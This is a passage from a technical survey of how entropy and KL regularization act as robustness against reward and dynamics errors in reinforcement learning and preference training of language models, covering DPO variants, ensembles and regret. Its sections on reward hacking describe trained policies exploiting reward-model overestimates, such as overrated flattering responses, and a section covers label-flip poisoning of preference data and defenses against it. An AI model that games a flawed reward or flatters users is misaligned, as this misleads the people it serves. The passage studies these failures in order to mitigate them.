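### How the result developed

The idea began in statistics, with a 2004 result by Grünwald and Dawid that Eysenbach and Levine (2019) build on in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*. One player chooses a distribution, and an opponent announces a forecast $q$ and suffers a loss of $-\log q(x)$ when $x$ occurs. The opponent's best forecast is the distribution itself, which makes the expected loss equal to the distribution's entropy. This loss is 0.693 per toss for a fair coin and 0.325 for a 90/10 coin. A player who wants to be hard to predict should therefore choose the distribution with the highest entropy.

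Ortega and Lee added the reference policy and the exponential penalty on the adversary's changes to the reward, for the case of a single decision. They were modeling agents that lack the resources to evaluate every option, and the KL penalty represented the effort of moving from a prior policy to a better one. With an adversary in the model, such an agent has another reason to act at random, because a random policy is harder to exploit.

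Eysenbach and Levine extended the game to maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which adds an entropy bonus at every step of a longer task. Their adversary can pick any policy $q$, and it changes the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ from $r(s,a)$ to $r(s,a) - \log q(a|s)$. As in the forecasting game, the adversary's best choice is the agent's own policy, and the expected change in reward then equals the entropy bonus.

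*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) generalized the result to any concave objective that depends on how often a policy takes each action in each state. Some of these objectives include no reward. In imitation learning, for instance, the objective may be only to stay close to an expert's behavior. The implied adversary then has to keep the reward high where the expert goes while making the best achievable total reward as low as possible.

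Husain and colleagues also prove that the regularized policy is optimal, in the ordinary sense, for the worst-case reward. They find this striking, but it is a weak property. For entropy regularization, they show that the worst-case reward has the form

$$r'(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

where $V$ assigns a number to each state, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. When one adds up these rewards over an episode, with discounting, the terms cancel and only $V$ at the starting state remains. Every policy therefore earns the same total, and every policy is optimal for that reward. In the two-response example, always giving B is also optimal once both altered rewards are 0.620.

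Brekelmans and colleagues brought these results together, derived the explicit limit on the adversary for KL and a wider family of divergences, and showed how the indifference extends to longer tasks. In each state, the worst-case reduction in an action's reward equals the action's advantage, which is the amount by which its value exceeds the state's penalized value.

They illustrate this with a small grid world in which an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. When the agent is next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving toward it and raises the reward for moving toward the water. A stronger penalty lets the policy withstand larger reward reductions but lowers the penalized objective. The experiment shows the adversary described by the theory and doesn't test the policies against any other kind of error.

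### Uncertain dynamics

An agent's model of how the world responds to its actions can also be wrong. Derman and colleagues show that such errors lead to a different penalty. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state, so an error in the transition probabilities costs more when the values are larger. Suppose the errors at each state lie in Euclidean balls, with radius $\alpha_r$ for rewards and $\alpha_P$ for transition probabilities. The robust value then subtracts

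$$\alpha_r\|\pi_s\| + \gamma\,\alpha_P\,\|v\|\,\|\pi_s\|$$

at each state, where $\pi_s$ is the list of action probabilities there and $v$ is the list of all states' values. The first term is the familiar norm penalty for uncertain rewards. The second also depends on the values, which themselves depend on the penalty, so a planner has to solve for both together.

In a world with two states worth 10 each, two equally likely actions, $\alpha_P = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the dynamics penalty is 0.09 per step, even though no error in the transition probabilities can change the expected value when both states are worth the same. The penalty is still positive because the ball includes changes after which the probabilities no longer sum to 1, so the penalty guards partly against dynamics that can't exist.

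The proof that planning converges also requires a small radius, below $(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ states. With 25 states and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about 0.002. However, planning with the penalty is much faster than with a robust method that solves a minimization problem at every update. On a 5-by-5 grid world, the penalized method took 0.03 seconds and the robust method took 118.6, compared with 0.01 for ordinary planning. Derman and colleagues also checked that the robust and penalized methods assign the same value to one fixed policy, but they did not test the policies that planning produced in a changed environment.

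Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, take another route, which turns changed dynamics into changed rewards. They write the total reward under the new dynamics as an average under the old ones, with each trajectory weighted by how much more or less likely it has become. Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality makes the change in probability a term subtracted from the reward, and the argument for reward errors then applies. The agent has to train on a pessimistic reward,

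$$\bar r = \frac{1}{T}\log r + \mathcal{H}(s'|s,a),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps and $\mathcal{H}(s'|s,a)$ is the entropy of the next state. The reward $r$ must be positive. Because of the logarithm, a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 costs as much as a fall from 2 to 1. Computing the entropy term requires knowledge of the dynamics, unless they are equally noisy everywhere, in which case it is a constant.

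Their theorem bounds the worst-case return from below by $T$ times the exponential of the entropy-regularized objective for $\bar r$. As printed, this bound is too high. In a one-step task with a reward that is always 1, two equally likely actions and two equally likely next states, the bound is 4, but the return is only 1.69 under any dynamics, even with the entropy bonus. The error arises because the proof replaces the limit $\epsilon$ on the adversary with a penalty but doesn't subtract $\epsilon$ from the result. In this example, $\epsilon$ must be at least $\log 4$ for the adversary's set to contain even the original dynamics, so subtracting it in the exponent lowers the bound to at most 1. If $\epsilon$ is fixed in advance, the corrected bound still rises with the objective, so maximizing the objective is still justified.

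### What the experiments found

Several experiments evaluate policies on the worst reward in the theorem's set. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) used ten problems with five options each and noisy rewards. Maximum entropy learning converged to the best possible worst-case reward. Fictitious play, an older method that alternates between improving the policy and worsening the reward, failed unless it was given the rewards of options it hadn't chosen.

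Their 2021 paper reports a similar test on four simulated control tasks, in which only the maximum entropy method did well on the worst-case reward. These tests confirm the algebra but provide little evidence about robustness in practice. The worst-case reward is $r - \log \pi$, so evaluating a policy on it adds the entropy bonus to the policy's score. Maximum entropy learning optimizes that total directly. Standard reinforcement learning omits the bonus, and fictitious play, which also trains against worst-case rewards, optimizes the total less directly.

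Husain and colleagues ran a more informative test, because they chose the reward errors themselves. They trained soft actor-critic, a standard maximum entropy method, on a corrupted reward and then measured its performance on the true one. In the Pendulum task, they added about 5 to the reward wherever it was −5 or lower, which made bad positions look acceptable. Using some entropy gave better performance on the true reward than using none, but an entropy weight of 1 made performance worse. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they added about 3 wherever the reward was zero or negative. Entropy helped again, but raising the weight to 2.5 made performance worse.

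The theory is consistent with that pattern. A larger entropy weight protects against a larger set of reward errors, but the policy gives up reward to guard against errors that aren't there. As the weight grows without limit, the policy ignores the reward and acts at random. However, the evidence comes from only two tasks, and entropy also helps an agent explore during training. The experiments can't separate that effect from robustness to reward errors.

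Eysenbach and Levine also changed the physical task after training. They trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a goal, then placed an obstacle on the usual route. The policy from standard reinforcement learning always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum entropy policy had learned many routes, and some of them still worked. In a peg insertion task, they searched for the hole displacement that worsened each policy's performance most. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the displacement was small, but only the maximum entropy policy succeeded at 1.5 and 2 centimeters. Neither did well at larger displacements.

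The amount of entropy also mattered when the researchers knocked the puck sideways mid-episode. Only the policy trained with the largest entropy weight withstood the larger displacements. On tasks where object masses changed after training, maximum entropy learning with a large entropy weight was at least competitive with two methods designed for robustness.

Adding random noise to an ordinary policy did not have the same effect. In a navigation task with penalized regions, noise helped an ordinary policy get around a new obstacle, but it also pushed the agent into those regions. The maximum entropy policy acted almost deterministically near them and more randomly elsewhere.

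These results are the best evidence that entropy regularization makes policies robust in practice. They support the theorem about dynamics only loosely, because Eysenbach and Levine don't describe using the pessimistic reward in the robot tasks. A simpler explanation for most of them is that the policy learned several ways to do the task.

### Which reward-model errors the penalty covers

Brekelmans and colleagues mention learning from human preferences as an application. If we treat a whole response as a single action, RLHF is a one-step problem for each prompt, and the result applies directly. Let $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ be the true reward, so the reward model overestimates a response by $\hat r - r_{\mathrm{true}}$. If these overestimates satisfy the limit on $\Delta$, the policy's expected true reward is at least the penalized objective.

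Read strictly, the condition is demanding. A reward model that is right about every response except one, which it overrates, already violates it, because the average of the exponentials then exceeds 1. The adversary can overrate some responses only if it underrates others. One can relax the condition by adding a constant $c$ to the true reward, just large enough to satisfy the limit, and subtracting it again from the guarantee:

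$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_{\mathrm{true}}] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - c, \qquad c = \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{(\hat r - r_{\mathrm{true}})/\beta}\big].$$

The guarantee is useful when $c$ is small. The average inside $c$ is over the reference policy's responses, so the size of $c$ depends on how common an error was before training.

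Suppose every response to a prompt is equally good, but the reward model scores flattering responses 1 point too high. The table shows $c$ and how often the best penalized policy produces a flattering response.

| Flattery under the reference policy | $c$ at $\beta = 0.1$ | Flattery after training | $c$ at $\beta = 1$ | Flattery after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.002 | 2.2% | 0.000002 | 0.0003% |
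| 1% | 0.54 | 99.6% | 0.017 | 2.7% |
| 50% | 0.93 | over 99.9% | 0.62 | 73% |

With $\beta = 1$, the penalty almost completely contains an error that affects 1% of the reference policy's responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same error dominates the optimized policy's responses. If the reference model flatters half the time, neither coefficient helps much. The penalty thus protects against overestimates that are rare under the reference policy and not too large compared with $\beta$. If extreme errors are common enough to make the average infinite, the guarantee provides no protection.

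This matches one common account of reward hacking, in which training finds strange responses that the starting model would almost never give and that the reward model scores far too highly. It fits badly with errors that human raters share. If raters like confident answers whether or not they are correct, and the starting model already gives many of them, the reward model is wrong about common responses, whose rewards the adversary can't reduce by much.

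The guarantee also does not imply that training improved the model. In the two-response example with $\beta = 1$, true rewards of 0.412 for A and 1.609 for B are within the limit. With these rewards, the trained policy earns 0.734, which is above its guarantee of 0.620 but below the reference policy's 1.011, so training made the model worse.

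## Robust preference optimization and the penalties it becomes

Many developers skip the separate reward model and train a language model directly on human comparisons. The most popular method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does this using the formula for the best KL-penalized policy. An adversary can then change the comparisons or choose among the rewards that would explain them.

### How DPO removes the reward model

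Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, started from the best policy for a reward $r$ under the KL penalty, $\pi(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z.$$

The standard model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that a rater prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ as $\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The term $\beta \log Z$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the implied reward gap

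$$m = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

DPO minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(m)$ over the dataset, where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the probability of the chosen response from 10% to 20% and lowered that of the other from 10% to 5%. The implied gap $m$ is then 0.14, so the model assigns a probability of 0.53 to the rater preferring $y_w$, and the loss is 0.63.

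A pair's influence on training is proportional to $1 - \sigma(m)$, which is largest when the model disagrees with the label. This weighting helps correct the model's mistakes, but it does harm when the label is wrong. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) identifies these strong updates as a weakness of DPO on mislabeled or ambiguous pairs.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* that DPO is already distributionally robust. They describe DPO as choosing the policy with the highest reward inside a KL ball around the reference policy. But the learner makes that choice, so there is no adversary. They also found that a smaller $\beta$ worked better when the reference model had learned from low-quality text. On movie reviews, with only low-quality text, a $\beta$ of 0.01 beat 0.1. This makes sense because a policy should move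 further from a bad starting point. However, a smaller $\beta$ gives less protection against errors in the reward, as the worst-case formula for the KL penalty shows. The best $\beta$ therefore depends on whether the reference model or the reward is less reliable.

### Exponential weights in two directions

The results on reweighting training examples carry over to comparisons. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, put a KL ball of radius $\rho$ around the joint distribution of prompts, response pairs and labels. If $\ell$ is the DPO loss on a pair, the worst case over that ball is

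$$\min_{\tau > 0} \; \tau\rho + \tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\ell/\tau}\big].$$

KLDPO fixes the temperature $\tau$ instead of solving for it, and weights each pair in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, so pairs with higher losses $\ell$ count for more.

Wu and colleagues' method, Dr. DPO, also uses a KL ball around the dataset, but it reweights the pairs in the opposite direction. It looks for the distribution that maximizes the average log-likelihood of the labels. The loss is the negative of the log-likelihood, so this is the distribution on which the model does best. With a fixed temperature $\beta'$, the training loss becomes

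$$-\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell/\beta'}\big].$$

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes each pair's weight as proportional to $p^{1/\beta'}$, where $p = \sigma(m)$ is the probability the model gives to the label, so pairs with high losses count for less.

If two preference pairs have losses of 0.1 and 1.0, their average loss is 0.55. At a temperature of 1, KLDPO weights the pairs 0.58 and 1.42, which gives a worst-case objective of 0.65. Dr. DPO weights them 1.42 and 0.58, which gives a loss of 0.45. At high temperatures, KLDPO's objective is approximately the mean loss plus a variance penalty. Dr. DPO's is approximately the mean minus the same variance term, so for a given mean, uneven losses lower it.

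The next table combines these weights with DPO's own factor of $1 - p$ to show each pair's influence relative to a pair with $p = 1/2$.

| Probability the model gives the label | DPO | KLDPO, $\tau = 1$ | Dr. DPO, $\beta' = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 9 | 0.36 |

Dr. DPO gives very little weight to a label that is improbable under the model, which suits data with random labeling mistakes. KLDPO gives such a label five times the relative influence it has in DPO, which suits a dataset where a minority of raters have different preferences and future users may resemble that minority. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) describes the same choice in general terms, with a positive exponent magnifying outliers and a negative one suppressing them.

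A mistaken label and a sincere minority preference both produce a high loss, so a developer can't tell them apart from the loss alone. Dr. DPO tends to suppress the minority's preferences, while KLDPO tends to amplify the mistakes. Choosing between the two methods requires outside information, such as repeated ratings of the same pair or knowledge of who the raters were.

The two methods are "robust" in different senses. Dr. DPO resists bad data, in the tradition of robust statistics, but lacks the kind of worst-case guarantee that DRO provides. Wu and colleagues prove a bound for an ideal distribution with correct labels, but they apply it to the log-likelihood, so it limits how well the model can do on that distribution and doesn't limit how badly it can do.

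### Moving the pairs, or only the labels

Xu and colleagues' other method, WDPO, uses a Wasserstein ball, so the adversary can move pairs to places where there is no training data. For a type-2 ball, the exact worst case is

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \lambda\rho^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sup_z \big[\ell(z) - \lambda\, d(z, z_i)^2\big].$$

Nobody can search over every possible prompt and response, so the code adds the first-order penalty instead:

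$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(z_i) + \rho\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|\nabla_z \ell(z_i)\|^2}.$$

Xu and colleagues take this approximation from Gao and co-authors' work. Its error is of order $1/n$, provided the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Like Duchi and Namkoong's shrinking ball, a radius that small protects against an unlucky sample but not against the change in preferences that WDPO is meant to handle. The gradient is also hard to interpret for text, because it is taken with respect to a sentence's numerical representation, and points near that representation usually don't correspond to any sentence.

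Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared error. Their starting point is REBEL, a method that samples two responses from the current policy $\pi_t$, scores them with a reward model, and fits the change in the policy to the difference in scores:

$$\ell = \left(\frac{1}{s}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_t(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_t(y_2)}\right] - \big[r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big]\right)^2,$$

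where $s$ is a step size. They then take the worst case of this loss over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared ball. The Wasserstein version again adds a gradient penalty, and the KL version again uses exponential weights. For the chi-squared ball, the code searches for a single threshold $c$, using the dual

$$\min_c \; c + \sqrt{1 + \rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, \ell - c)^2\big]}.$$

At small radii, this equals the mean plus $\sqrt{\rho V}$. When the radius is large enough that this formula would give easy examples negative weights, the threshold rises above their losses and they get zero weight instead.

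Sahu and Wells also prove a faster convergence rate. Xu and colleagues showed only that the error in the robust policy's parameters shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. For policies that are log-linear in known features, Sahu and Wells prove a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for their own methods and for WDPO and KLDPO, so halving the error takes only 4 times as much data, as in ordinary DPO. These rates describe how close training gets to the best robust policy for a chosen set, but they don't help in choosing the set.

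Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, consider all these sets too broad. An adversary who controls the joint distribution can put weight on prompts that users will almost never send, although a KL ball limits it to prompts already in the dataset. Their method, DPO-PRO, keeps the distribution of prompts and responses fixed and lets the adversary change only the probability $q$ that people prefer the first response, within a chi-squared ball around an estimate. The worst case shifts $q$ by up to $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$ away from the response the model favors.

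This reduction is exact for every policy, and *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states it too. The two possible DPO losses on a pair differ by exactly the implied reward gap $m$, so the robust loss is the ordinary loss plus

$$\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|m|,$$

as long as the adversary doesn't push the probability past 0 or 1. Because it is an absolute-value penalty, like the lasso's, it can set the gap exactly to zero. Take $\rho = 0.1$ and a model free to fit each pair separately. If raters prefer the first response 90% of the time, ordinary training leads to a gap of 2.20 and robust training to 1.42. If they prefer it 60% of the time, ordinary training leads to a gap of 0.41 and robust training to none.

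The penalty vanishes when $q$ is 0 or 1, so DPO-PRO is ordinary DPO when the labels record only which response won and are treated as certain. It needs soft labels, such as a judge's estimate that 70% of people would prefer the first response, and its protection depends on those estimates being uncertain where the labels are unreliable. Kim and colleagues report that it withstood noisy labels better than DPO and earlier robust variants on the general dataset UltraFeedback and in a simulated maternal health program.

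### Tests with flipped labels and changed preferences

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on about 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, after flipping a random share of the labels. Accuracy is the percentage of test pairs in which the model's implied reward is higher for the response the rater chose. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the chosen response in the dataset. rDPO corrects the loss for an assumed rate of flipped labels.

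| Method | Accuracy, 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | Win rate, 0% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 61.3 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.5 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO has the highest accuracy at every noise level, which is the result its weights should produce. The win rates are harder to believe, so they are weaker evidence than the accuracy results. Dr. DPO's win rate rises by 5 points when 40% of the labels are wrong, and there is no obvious reason why bad labels would improve a model's writing.

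Wu and colleagues tested only on movie reviews whether a different KL strength could do as well, and there lowering $\beta$ did not make up for having 40% of the labels flipped. In the dialogue experiments, they compared the methods at the same $\beta$ of 0.1. At 40% noise, Dr. DPO ended slightly closer to the reference model than DPO, with a KL divergence of 7.96 versus 8.32, so it did not gain by moving further away.

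Xu and colleagues tested changes in preferences instead. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded expressions of fear and evaluated it on mixtures that increasingly rewarded anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and got much worse as the mixture changed, while the robust methods, WDPO and KLDPO, stayed stable. In another, they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on pairs of objectives from ArmoRM, a reward model with many separate scores, and tested it on five objectives, including three not used in training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five.

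In their largest experiment, they labeled responses with ArmoRM's overall score, then tested the models on standard benchmarks. The table gives percentage scores for instruction following (IFEval), competition mathematics (MATH) and multistep reasoning (MUSR). The DPO row for the 1B model shows the early-stopped version.

| Model | Method | IFEval | MATH | MUSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | DPO | 48 | 8 | 35 |
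| Llama 1B | WDPO, $\rho = 0.01$ | 52 | 9 | 34 |
| Llama 1B | KLDPO, $\tau = 0.05$ | 56 | 8 | 32 |
| Llama 3B | DPO | 55 | 8 | 36 |
| Llama 3B | WDPO, $\rho = 0.005$ | 62 | 6 | 36 |
| Llama 3B | KLDPO, $\tau = 0.005$ | 74 | 19 | 35 |
| Llama 8B | DPO | 62 | 3 | 44 |
| Llama 8B | KLDPO, $\tau = 0.01$ | 75 | 22 | 36 |

KLDPO's gains on instruction following and mathematics are large, but at 8B it lost 8 points on multistep reasoning. The largest model scored 3% on MATH after DPO, which suggests that DPO damaged it. The main comparison omits the models' scores before training, so KLDPO may only have done less damage than DPO.

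The temperatures are also extreme. Taken at face value, $\tau = 0.005$ gives a pair about 485 million times the weight of one whose loss is 0.1 lower, so nearly all the weight goes to the pair with the highest loss. With many mislabeled pairs, that would probably be disastrous, but Xu and colleagues kept only the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt, so few labels were doubtful. The only plain regularizer they tested was early stopping on the 1B model, which barely changed DPO's scores. They didn't compare the robust methods with DPO at other KL strengths.

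*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) comes closest to a fair comparison with a plain penalty. The adversary may flip any $K$ labels. In a log-linear policy, flipping a label changes that pair's gradient by a fixed amount, proportional to the distance between the two responses' features. The defense drops the $K$ pairs with the greatest distances before training, without trying to identify the flipped labels. A softer version gives those pairs less weight instead.

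They flipped 30% of 160,000 training pairs from Reddit-based preference data and measured the KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns on clean data. Dropping the pairs with the greatest distances reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018 when the attacker had flipped exactly those pairs, a test that favors the defense by design. Against an attacker with a specific target policy, they penalized the squared distance of the parameters from the reference at the same strength in every method.

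| Method, all with the same penalty | Divergence from the clean policy |
|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | 0.1296 |
| Less weight on high-impact pairs | 0.1232 |
| High-impact pairs dropped | 0.1176 |

The defense therefore helps beyond the penalty, but the reduction is at most 9%. Both methods used the same penalty strength, and plain DPO might have done better with a stronger penalty. The policy is also a linear model on fixed text features, so the result may not carry over to a language model.

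### An adversary that chooses the reward

Even if every label is right, many different rewards can explain a finite set of comparisons. They can disagree wildly about responses that no rater ever saw. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, let an adversary choose among them. Let $L(r)$ be the average loss of reward $r$ on the comparisons. The policy solves

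$$\max_\pi \min_r \; \eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big) + L(r).$$

The adversary chooses a reward function $r$ to make the policy's reward low, but $L(r)$ increases as $r$ fits the data worse. The parameter $\eta$ sets how much the adversary can gain by accepting a worse fit. Lowering every reward by the same amount would leave the fit unchanged, so the objective subtracts the reward of a baseline policy $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$, which removes any gain from such a shift.

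The reduction takes three steps. First, swap the maximum and the minimum. Next, solve for the policy. The best policy for a given reward, $\pi_r$, has the form that DPO starts from, and its reward minus the KL penalty is $\beta \log Z$. The part in brackets is now

$$\beta\log Z - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right].$$

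Finally, use DPO's formula to write the reward through the policy everywhere. $L(r)$ becomes the DPO loss, and the $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ term is a constant, which leaves

$$\min_\pi \; L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[\log \pi(y)].$$

The second term is an imitation loss, which developers use to train a model on example responses. Liu and colleagues call the combination regularized preference optimization (RPO). They use the responses that raters preferred as the baseline, so the penalty rises as the model makes those responses less likely.

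Their example has three possible responses and one comparison, in which a rater preferred A to B.

| Response | True reward | Reference policy | A DPO solution | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0 |

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of B's probability to A's, so it reaches its minimum when B has probability 0, however the rest is divided between A and C. One solution gives half the probability to C, a bad response that appears in no comparison, and its expected true reward is 0.5, below the reference policy's 0.675. Adding the imitation loss leaves only the solution that always gives A. The adversary can lower the reward for C without worsening the fit to the comparisons, so a cautious policy avoids C, and would do so even if C were the best response.

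The example also shows why DPO's built-in KL penalty is not enough. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the implied reward gap between two responses, but when a single comparison is treated as certain, that gap can still grow without limit. Liu and colleagues point out that changing $\beta$ only rescales each pair's gradient, while the imitation loss changes its direction.

The two problems share only their best policy, so the proof doesn't cover a network whose training stopped early. The proof also swaps the maximum and minimum, which is valid if any mixture of two allowed rewards is itself allowed. Linear rewards meet this condition, but the rewards that a given neural network can represent generally don't.

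Liu and colleagues prove that the policy's true reward approaches that of any competing policy the comparisons cover well, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons, even if the comparisons don't cover every response. But the constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Even with a coverage coefficient and a complexity factor of 1, it takes more than about 290 comparisons to bring the bound below the reward range if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and more than about 30 million if they lie between 0 and 5.

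Liu and colleagues retrained two 7-billion-parameter chat models from the Zephyr series. GPT-4 preferred RPO's responses to DPO's 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other. With 150 prompts, the standard error is about 4 points, so neither result is clearly better than chance. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares responses with GPT-4's and corrects for length, RPO scored 23.3% and DPO 21.2% for the first model, and 15.5% and 15.4% for the second. The largest gain reported on their poster is on GSM8K's school math problems, from 45.3% to 49.9%. They tuned $\eta$ but kept DPO's $\beta$ unchanged, so RPO had one more tuned setting.

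During DPO training, the log probability of the preferred responses fell steadily, and RPO largely prevented this. The imitation loss directly rewards high probability on those responses, so the result confirms that the penalty works as written but provides little support for the adversarial account. Other developers had already added an imitation loss to preference training without any such account. Liu and colleagues contribute a reason to add it and a condition that the baseline should be a policy the comparisons cover.

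### Stronger penalties and disagreeing reward models

Another way to guard against unseen responses is to change the penalty inside DPO. Huang and co-authors do this in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) by adding a chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence. If the penalty is $\beta(\mathrm{KL} + \tfrac12\chi^2)$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r(y) = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right) + \text{constant}.$$

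The code is almost the same as DPO's, with the probability ratio added to its logarithm, but the resulting policy can be very different. Suppose all responses are equally good, $\beta = 0.1$, and the learned reward overrates one in a million of the reference model's responses by 1.4. With the KL penalty, the best policy gives those responses 55% of the time. With the added chi-squared term, it gives them about 0.001% of the time, because the reward needed for a large ratio grows in proportion to the ratio instead of its logarithm. The added term would also hold back a rare response that deserved its high reward.

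Their guarantee, like Liu and colleagues', depends mainly on how well the data cover the policy one wants to match. Its leading terms are smallest when $\beta$ is proportional to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the statistical error and $C$ measures coverage. A developer usually doesn't know $C$, so $\beta$ still needs tuning in practice.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several DPO policies on separate parts of the data and combine them with a worst-case rule that favors responses on which the policies agree. For problems small enough to list every response, they prove a guarantee that requires the data to cover only the policy used for comparison, while guarantees for ordinary DPO require coverage of all policies.

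Developers who keep an explicit reward model can use an ensemble in a similar way. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a distribution of possible rewards for each response. An adversary can replace it with any other distribution, at a price of $\beta$ times the KL divergence. The reward to use in training is then

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

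This formula includes three rules that developers had been using for ensembles. It approaches the average score as $\beta$ grows and the lowest score as $\beta$ shrinks. If the distribution is Gaussian, it equals the mean minus a variance penalty of $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

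| | Exact formula | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | −0.84 | −5.8 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the variance penalty produces a score far below the lowest score from any of the models. Hahami and colleagues note this problem but still recommend the penalty as the default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate the exact formula well. That advice is risky at the small values of $\beta$ common in preference training.

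They also present the formula as a way to set the strength of the variance penalty without tuning. This works only because they use the same $\beta$ for the penalty on the adversary and the KL penalty on the policy. They acknowledge that the two serve different purposes and need not be equal, and a developer who sets them separately has to tune the strength of the variance penalty again. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper gives a formula with the opposite sign, which raises the reward of uncertain responses, so uncertainty does not by itself require caution.

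All of these ensemble methods rely on the models disagreeing where they are wrong. Models trained on similar data often share mistakes, including errors from the raters, which makes the variance small and the penalty almost zero. Hahami and colleagues cite experiments by Eisenstein and co-authors in which taking the lowest score did worse than averaging when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

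## Worst-case regret gives a different policy from worst-case value

The robust objectives so far score a decision by its worst-case loss or reward. They could instead score it by its worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the decision's reward and the best reward possible under the same conditions. With the same ambiguity set, switching to regret can change the implied penalty, reverse its effect or remove it.

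Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, applied regret to planning with uncertain rewards. They credit Savage with suggesting the criterion, though not with endorsing it. For a policy $\pi$ and a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible rewards, the worst-case regret is

$$\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \Big[ \max_{\beta} \langle \beta, r \rangle - \langle \pi, r \rangle \Big],$$

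where $\beta$ is the policy that would have been best if $r$ had been known. If a policy's worst-case regret is 0.2, no other policy can beat it by more than 0.2 under any reward in the set.

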